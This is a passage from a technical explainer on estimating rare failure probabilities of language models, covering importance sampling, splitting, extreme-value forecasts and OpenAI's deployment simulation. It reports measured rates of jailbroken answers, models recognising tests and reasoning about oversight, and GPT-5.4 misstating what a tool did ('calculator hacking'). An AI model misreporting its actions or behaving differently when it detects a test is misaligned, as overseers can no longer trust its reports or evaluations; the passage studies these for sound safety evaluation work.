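Only the p in the last row determines the deployment value. The other two are easier to measure, and most of the new methods estimate one of them.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. Each model generated one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

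| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column does not give the chance that a user gets a harmful answer, because a request that produces one only once in 10,000 responses on average still has a 63% chance of being counted. The column does show that testing a single greedy answer misses most of the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test, but Llama fails on more requests when each request is repeated.

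The full experiment takes more than 3 million responses per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues draw the responses from a less safe variant of the model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer in 200 of 500 responses, and the average weight of those 200 is 1/2,000. The estimate for the original model is then 0.4 × 1/2,000, or 2×10⁻⁴, the same as p for fast. In contrast, 500 responses from the original model would probably include no harmful answer.

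As in any long episode, the weight is a product with one factor per token, so it can become extremely large. To limit it, Angell and colleagues can mix the variant's token probabilities with the original model's. In an equal mixture, no factor exceeds 2, but over 100 tokens the product could still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, which makes every later factor exactly 1. If they switch after ten tokens, the weight can't exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and then used them for all requests.

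With 1,000 weighted responses per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used it on innocent but leading questions, measuring how often the model flattered the user's opinion or invented facts. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

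### Can anyone check an estimate of 5×10⁻¹²?

Small changes in wording can shift these probabilities greatly. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, none of them intended to get around safeguards. The following examples are from requests they picked at random.

| Model | Estimate for the original wording | Highest estimate among 25 paraphrases |
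|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0×10⁻¹² | 1.5×10⁻³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3×10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The right-hand column is easy to check, because a harmful answer with a probability of 0.28 usually appears within a few responses. Angell and colleagues sampled from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared sooner, as predicted.

The comparison sample is too small to confirm the smallest estimates. At a probability of 5×10⁻¹², plain sampling would take 200 billion responses on average to produce one harmful answer. The sample had 10,000 responses per request, and by the rule of three, 10,000 harmless responses only put the probability below about 3×10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times the estimate.

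The accuracy check also excluded every request for which the 10,000 plain responses contained no harmful answer, so the rarest cases were the most likely to be left out. Even when harmful answers appeared, the reference estimate could be inaccurate. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a plain sample of this size contains a harmful answer only about 10% of the time, and the resulting estimate is then at least 10⁻⁴. For an observed rate of 10⁻³, the exact 95% interval runs from 4.8×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻³ (the paper prints the upper limit as 1.8×10⁻⁴, which is below the estimate).

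The 5×10⁻¹² figure is also doubtful because the method estimates how often the judge would call a response harmful, including false alarms. For the figure to be right, the judge would have to raise fewer than one false alarm in 200 billion responses to that request. It is much more plausible that the variant's sample missed some responses that the judge would flag. In another example, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, although one paraphrase of the same request has an estimate of 0.14.

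This uncertainty matters little for most purposes. If users chose evenly among 25 paraphrases, and one had a probability of 0.28, the average would be 1.1% whether the other 24 were near 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹². The tiny values would matter if someone used them to certify that one exact prompt is safe.

### Variants that fail in other ways

A less safe variant is useful only if it fails in the same ways as the original model. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer to a prompt, kind A with probability 2×10⁻⁵ and kind B with probability 1.8×10⁻⁴, for a total of 2×10⁻⁴. The variant gives kind A answers half the time, but it gives kind B answers as rarely as the original does.

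With 1,000 responses from the variant, there is an 84% chance that kind B never appears. In that case, the estimate is about 2×10⁻⁵, with a computed relative error of 3%, and the estimated value of fast is +8, above the +7 of careful. If kind B appears once, its weight of 1 adds 0.001 to the estimate, and the estimated value of fast drops to about −92.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two things a variant has to get right. For n responses,

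squared relative error = [(1 − r)/r + D/r]/n,

where r is the share of the variant's responses that are failures. D measures how far the mix of failures differs from the original model's. To compute it, divide each failure's share among the original model's failures by its share among the variant's, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the variant's failures. If the proportions match, D is zero. In the example, r is about 0.5, which is excellent, but D is about 2,250. The true relative error is therefore 212%, hardly better than the 224% from 1,000 plain responses.

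D is hard to estimate from the sample because the variant seldom produces the failures that contribute most to D. Yang and colleagues adjust their variant step by step to make the event more common while keeping the variant close to the original model, and monitor the weights as they go. They acknowledge that the observed weights cannot prove that the variant covers failures nobody has observed.

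Their tests are more demanding than a comparison with 10,000 samples. They used more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens in the text, whose probabilities they could establish independently. Some of these probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁹. The tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the variant.

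Efficient estimates can still be imprecise. For GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 responses were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events. An error of that size in p for the policy "fast" would allow policy values from about +9 to −307. The estimates are still useful to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the probability of a failure is nearer to one in a million or one in a billion.

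Researchers have also tried using a less safe variant without importance weights. They sample from a series of models between the variant and the original, measure the share of harmful responses where such responses are common, and extrapolate the trend to the original. If the share is 10%, 1% and 0.1% at three evenly spaced points and the original is one step further, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the share fell almost linearly. Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to identify the requests that the model would eventually comply with.

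That test measured how well the method ranks requests. Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, so a good ranking does not show that the probabilities are right. The trend can also bend outside the measured range, and more responses at the measured points would not reveal the bend. The line would also miss kind B and give an estimate of about 2×10⁻⁵, because kind A dominates wherever harmful answers are common.

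*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample rare outputs without using a variant of the model. A program cuts a response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result so that the sample shifts towards unusual texts. It then corrects for this shift to recover the original probabilities. The paper applies the method to a tiny model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million ordinary completions could show, though some estimates in the tail still changed substantially when the runs got longer.

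The drift needs a graded score, such as a readability index, because a binary judgement of "harmful" or "not harmful" provides no guidance until the program finds a harmful response. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it found none of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Random prompts and the cost of guessing too low

Wu and Hilton started the work on prompt distributions for language models with a deliberately narrow problem. They asked how often a model's next token is a particular one when the prompt is drawn at random from a stated distribution. The model always takes its most probable next token, so the only randomness is in the prompt.

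The problem is simple enough that brute-force sampling can establish the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight distributions on models with one, two and four layers. Some noise remains, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in such a sample, giving its reference value a relative error of nearly 50%.

Parulekar and Liu used this benchmark to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with their own version of multilevel splitting. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each of the model's internal states into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. It gets a million combinations from 1,000 prompts. But it wrongly treats the parts as independent, and it overestimated the rarest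 probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's splitting method also works on the model's internal states. It scores each sample by the margin between the target token and the strongest alternative, which measures how close the model came to producing the target. The estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. The method samples from a fitted approximation to the real distribution of internal states, and where the approximation had the wrong tails, some estimates were far too low.

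Which method is better depends on the penalty for each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of penalties for an estimate e of a true probability p:

penalty = ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = e.

A higher α makes underestimates more expensive relative to overestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. For any α, an evaluator who wants the lowest expected penalty should report an honest estimate. This property makes it a proper scoring rule. With ε negligible and the penalties rescaled so that they don't depend on p, tenfold errors cost the following:

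| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Very large |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | Very large |

Under squared error, a method that always returns zero scores better than one whose estimates are ten times too high. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the other. With α = 2, the recombination method did better because most of its errors were overestimates.

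The higher α is the better choice in the running example. If the estimate of p for fast is ten times too low, the estimated value of fast is +8, and an evaluator would choose it over careful. If the estimate is ten times too high, the estimated value is −190, and the ranking stays correct. The same overestimate for careful would give it an estimated value of −2, which is still above the true value of fast, but an evaluator might then decide to deploy neither.

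### Overlong answers to random text

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to full responses from much larger models. Its method, RareTrap, requires only sending prompts and reading answers, so it also works on commercial models.

Splitting over prompts is difficult because text has no obvious small changes to make between levels. RareTrap generates each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed rule turns the numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small helper model, and splitting then changes the numbers slightly, as subset simulation does with the loads on a building. The resulting prompts hardly resemble anything a user would write.

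The events are answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely. Both waste computing time, and a program can measure both on a graded scale. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the event, those 200 are enough to estimate its probability. Otherwise the first level grows to 1,000 prompts, and each later level keeps the tenth with the most extreme answers and adds 900 new prompts.

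With Qwen3-0.6B as the helper, the estimated probability of an overlong answer for ten models with public weights ranged from 1.3×10⁻³ for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort was lower, at 3.4×10⁻⁴ after 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one overlong answer.

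These figures depend heavily on the helper model because it determines the distribution of prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% when the model served as its own helper and 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B as the helper. This 59-fold difference shows why p needs a stated distribution of situations. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are not estimates of what happens in deployment. Using a common distribution allows models to be compared, but their ranking could change under another one.

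The researchers checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four cases, found good agreement, and claim accuracy only within the range of those comparisons. The method treats each prompt as having one fixed answer, as it does under greedy decoding, but the commercial models, Claude and GPT-5.4, ran with their usual random sampling. A prompt that passes a threshold once may therefore not pass it again.

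### A population with a known share of attackers

For the whole population of users, Wang and colleagues take the share of attackers, η, as an input. An automated attacker tried to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns for each of 2,016 behaviours, about half of them harmful. Their model of the population is then

p ≈ η × (success rate of the attacker at a given turn).

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and attacks succeed 5% to 25% of the time, p lies between 5×10⁻⁵ and 2.5×10⁻⁴. The same formula applies to the hostile users of fast, with a success rate of 20%.

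Wang and colleagues estimated these probabilities by subset simulation, using a score learned from the internal states of a judge model, and corrected the result with the score's precision and recall. Estimates from their best score were off by 2.6% on average for attacker shares of 0.1% and above. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% only shows agreement with a particular set of recorded attacks. The same judge model also decided which attacks had succeeded, so its mistakes affect both the estimates and the reference values.

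Subset simulation would improve the estimate little in this population because attacks often succeed. With a success rate of 20%, 1,000 plain attacks already give a relative error of about 6%. Harmful outputs are rare only because η is small, and multiplying the success rate by η accounts for that. Subset simulation would be more useful for a model that attackers almost never break, because plain attacks would then produce too few successes to estimate the success rate, and rescaling could not fix that.

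The formula also assumes that ordinary users contribute practically nothing, which no experiment with attackers can check.

The correction for precision and recall needs new labelled examples whenever the attacks change. With the correction fitted to the original attacks, the error on a different type of jailbreak was about 42%. After Wang and colleagues refitted it to the new type, the error was 2.9%. An evaluator who doesn't yet have successful examples of a new attack can't refit the correction.

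### When false alarms outnumber harmful answers

Length and repetition can be measured exactly, but identifying harm usually requires a judge, and in deployment most of a judge's flags can be false alarms. These false alarms can obscure the difference between two actions, even if the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000.

| | True p | Share of answers flagged | Value if every flag counted |
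|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 2×10⁻⁴ | 1.18×10⁻³ | −108 |
| careful | 10⁻⁵ | 1.01×10⁻³ | −93 |

The true probabilities differ by a factor of 20, but the flagged shares differ by only 17%. More answers would make the flagged shares more precise without bringing them closer to p.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate).

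When most flagged answers are false positives, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the evaluator takes that rate to be 0.11% when it is actually 0.10%, the corrected estimate for fast falls from 2×10⁻⁴ to about 9×10⁻⁵. At 0.12% it becomes negative. To keep this error below 10% of p, the evaluator needs about 3 million answers already known to be harmless. With a perfect judge, 500,000 ordinary answers would be enough to estimate p to within 10%.

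Importance sampling doesn't correct for false alarms, because it estimates the flagged share more efficiently, and that share includes them. False alarms can also add large errors to the estimate. If a less safe variant gives harmful answers half the time, its harmless answers have an average weight of about 2, since they are twice as common in the original model. One false alarm among 1,000 responses from the variant then adds about 0.002 to the estimate, ten times the true p for fast. With this judge, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%.

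Splitting has a related problem when the judge's score defines the levels. The program keeps the highest-scoring answers, so it collects harmless answers that the judge scores too high along with harmful ones.

People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged answers. The judge flags about 118 of 100,000 answers from fast, and a reviewer can identify the 18 harmful ones in a day. The reviewed count has a relative error of about 24% and leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. Finding those requires reading unflagged answers, nearly all of which are harmless.

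Comparing results across models can also limit how often the judge could be raising false alarms. In the experiment with 10,000 answers per request, Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer on 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate above about 2×10⁻⁵ per answer would have flagged more requests than this. At that same rate, at least 68% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B must have had a real harmful answer, so false alarms could explain only a small part of the 74.0% that had a flagged answer. But false alarms may be more common on the longer and stranger answers of a less cautious model, and checking this would require a person to read the answers.

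## Replaying deployment traffic and forecasting at scale

A developer who has already released a model has records of the situations that users create. Replaying them on a new model makes the test resemble deployment, so the evaluator doesn't need importance weights. The result is still a plain average, however, and gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Extreme-value forecasting tries to cover those failures by extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in a test to the worst query in a much larger set.

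### Regenerating the next response

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. For a new model X and an earlier model Y, it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
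2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and compute the share of responses it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

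If h is a prefix and P_Y(h) its frequency in conversations with Y, the forecast estimates

r(X→Y) = Σ P_Y(h) · P(X's next response is bad, given h).

Hostile users appear in this sample as often as they did in Y's deployment, so the evaluator doesn't have to know their share.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. OpenAI removed account identifiers and used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic, its coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of the models' real use.

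### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Here are six of the 20, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
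|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. Across all forecasts, including retrospective ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

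If the estimate of p were off by a factor of 1.5, the estimated value of fast would be between about −20 and −3, and fast would still rank below careful. If the estimate were 21 times too low, fast would appear to be worth about +9 and would rank first.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its system cards. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it is deliberately unrepresentative. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three model releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

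That result is less decisive than it looks, because only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4 and the rest are retrospective. Also, three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where the test set had produced no unsafe answers from either model and so could not show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts got the direction right nine times and Deployment Simulation eight times.

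Williams and colleagues scored each forecast of the rates by the probability it gave the observed counts. Deployment Simulation scored better than estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average difference. They say this should not count as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts from 6 March, the p-value was 0.13.

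A simpler baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did, was harder to beat. Deployment Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecasts were closer than the baseline's in eight of those 11 categories, compared with three of the other nine.

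Part of the error comes from the old prefixes and part from an unrealistic simulation. To separate the two, the team also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from that model's own deployment. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between the simulated rate and the real one must then come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause of the gap was software that generated responses differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

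### Misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

Deployment Simulation can also reveal problems that no one thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated responses would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, and the team ran the search after the fact.

For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team limited this claim to kinds that occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations. A new kind at that rate would occur 20 times on average in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The claim also assumes that the search detects every kind that occurs at least ten times.

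OpenAI puts the limit of the whole method at a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 would contain about 40 catastrophes under the fast policy but only two under the careful one. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. In the running example, a failure that rare would lower the policy's value by only 0.01 points. If each such failure caused a loss of a billion points, it would lower the value by 100.

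### How often models recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight.

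| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed prefixes | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional alignment tests | almost 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Conventional capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on live conversations often involved users who were trying out the model or wanted homework help.

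The similar rates for live and replayed conversations are good evidence that replaying adds no obvious sign of a test. They don't prove that a model could never tell the two apart, because a detector that flagged 5% of conversations at random would produce the same figures. The replay also used GPT-5.2 on its own old conversations, so the comparison can't show whether a new model would notice the change of style when continuing another model's replies.

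### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to publish their chats.

With about 100,000 regenerated responses per model, one flagged response corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

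On average, the WildChat forecasts were not much worse than those from recent private data. Williams and colleagues report a mean error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations. Individual errors could be much larger. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With an error of that size in p, the value of fast could be anywhere from about −209 to +8. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one misbehaves more, compared with 50% for guessing.

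Graders inside OpenAI can read a model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Hiding the reasoning raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The larger weakness is the age and content of the conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

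Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented high-risk situations, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. In that case, the agreement would not be evidence that ordinary chats measure the risk of rare, severe failures.

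### From bad responses to the value of a policy

Deployment Simulation estimates how often the new policy takes a bad action in states (the prefixes) that the old policy reached. But the new policy's value depends on the states it reaches itself, what happens after each action, and how large each loss is.

This can matter a lot. Suppose again that choosing fast leads to a near miss in 2% of episodes and choosing careful in 0.1%, and that 1% of near misses end in a crash. The old policy always chose careful, and an evaluator replays its recorded states with a new policy that always chooses fast.

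At the moment of choice, the new policy takes fast and the simulation stops after one step, before anything has gone wrong, so the grader flags nothing. Crashes appear only in the replayed near misses, which occur at the old policy's rate of 0.1%. The estimated catastrophe probability is therefore 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, and fast appears to be worth about +9 when its true value is −10. Replaying more states would not correct this error. A grader that counted near misses would detect the difference after one step, but someone would have to decide in advance that near misses matter.

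The error may be small for ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. But those experiments concerned tracked kinds of misbehaviour, which a grader can usually identify in one response.

The rate is also per response, while p is per episode. If every response has the same independent probability of causing a catastrophe, the risk accumulates over an episode as it does over repeated attacks. At 2×10⁻⁵ per response, an episode of ten responses has a p of about 2×10⁻⁴, the same as fast. An agent that takes 300 steps at the same risk per step has a p of about 0.6%, which would lower the value of fast to about −590. A per-response rate that looks acceptable for a chatbot can therefore be far too high for an agent that works for hours.

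### Simulated tools for long tasks

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, such as reading files, running programs or sending requests over a network. Replaying the turn requires a response to each call. The files have often changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. They had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. This model had the original conversation with its real tool outputs, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their outputs, and read-only access to network services.

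To test realism, the team asked a GPT-5.4-based judge to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated misbehaviour rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

This test is stricter than comparing recognition rates, but its result depends on the judge. The team alternated between improving the simulator and improving the judge over eight rounds, so the result shows only that this judge could no longer tell the difference, and a stronger model might still be able to.

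Rare tool failures make policy value hard to estimate. Suppose an agent destroys a database only if the backup service fails to respond, which happens in one call out of 1,000. A simulator that always returns a successful answer never triggers this catastrophe, and a judge that compares typical sessions would detect nothing unusual. The original conversations help because they preserve real failures at their real frequency. According to Williams and colleagues, they are less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and a new model's unfamiliar mistakes are likely to occur on such paths.

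### The worst query among many

Deployment Simulation needs about N conversations to find a failure that occurs once in N. Methods based on extreme-value theory can make do with fewer. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three families of distributions, almost regardless of how the ordinary values are distributed. Someone who knows the family can estimate its parameters from the largest values in a small sample and extrapolate to a larger one.

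*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces a harmful answer. Unlike a single response, which is either harmful or not, the elicitation probability shows how close a harmless-looking query came to producing a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(n) is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.

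The method has four steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability q of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest stands for roughly one query in 1,000, and the tenth for one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

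The straight line comes from the Gumbel distribution, one of the three families, and implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the following example, the test has 1,000 queries and the factor is two.

| Query | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 20 | 2×10⁻⁹ | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 10 | 4.5×10⁻⁵ | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
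| One in 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| One in a million | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

Even the most dangerous test query gives a harmful answer only about once in 22,000 responses, so an evaluator who draws one response per query would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the forecast implies that 100,000 queries would probably include one that gives a harmful answer about one time in 12.

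If each episode is a single response, p is the average elicitation probability over all queries, not the probability for the worst one. If the line in this example holds at every level, p is about 4×10⁻⁶, and more than 99% of it comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. The estimates are sensitive to the slope. With a factor of 1.5 per tenfold increase instead of two, the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of 1% instead of 8%, and p would be about five times lower.

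### Measured errors

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A variant of Claude, trained to be helpful without refusing, wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The targets were two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. Most tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a program can compute it exactly without generating responses.

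An extreme-value method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme-value method is also safer because its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

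They also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that no test query had reached. From 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude (a factor of about six), compared with about four orders of magnitude for the bell curve. If p for fast were too low by a factor of about six, its estimated value would be +6.5, just under the +7 of careful.

Checking for one fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated hundreds of responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of producing such a response would exceed one half.

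Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and predicted the worst case among the remaining 70%. The predictions were close at various thresholds.

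The new queries in this test closely resembled the old ones, however. The full set included 25 paraphrases of each request and was split at random. The chance that all 25 versions of a request fell into the larger part is about one in 7,500, so nearly every request appeared in both parts. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but it doesn't show how well the method works for requests on other subjects.

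### When the line does not continue

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even a small difference can matter, because the worst cases of two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart for large enough n, however similar the distributions are by standard measures. In one of the paper's experiments, the test contained only the mildest kind of attack while deployment contained the others, and the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

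The slope can also depend on who writes the queries. In an example from Jones and colleagues, two Claude models wrote queries against the same target. The stronger model's worst query was more dangerous, and the danger of the worst query rose faster as that model wrote more of them. A line fitted to one model's queries would therefore have given the wrong forecast for the other's. Real users vary much more than these two models, and attackers change their queries when a model resists.

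Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts labeled as toxic. The event they forecast was an answer beginning with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

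They trace such errors to three causes. Chance affects which queries are in the test, and with the usual fitting method this tends to make forecasts too high. The true relationship may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, deployment may contain a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

More precise elicitation probabilities don't correct for a type of query that is missing from the sample. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the example above miss a type that makes up one deployment query in 5,000 and always causes a catastrophe. The chance of missing it is 82%, the same as the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,000 visits to fast. The fitted line still implies a p of about 4×10⁻⁶, so with the returns of fast the estimated value is about +9.6, while the true value is about −10. The ten highest scores don't reveal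 this error because they all come from the common types.

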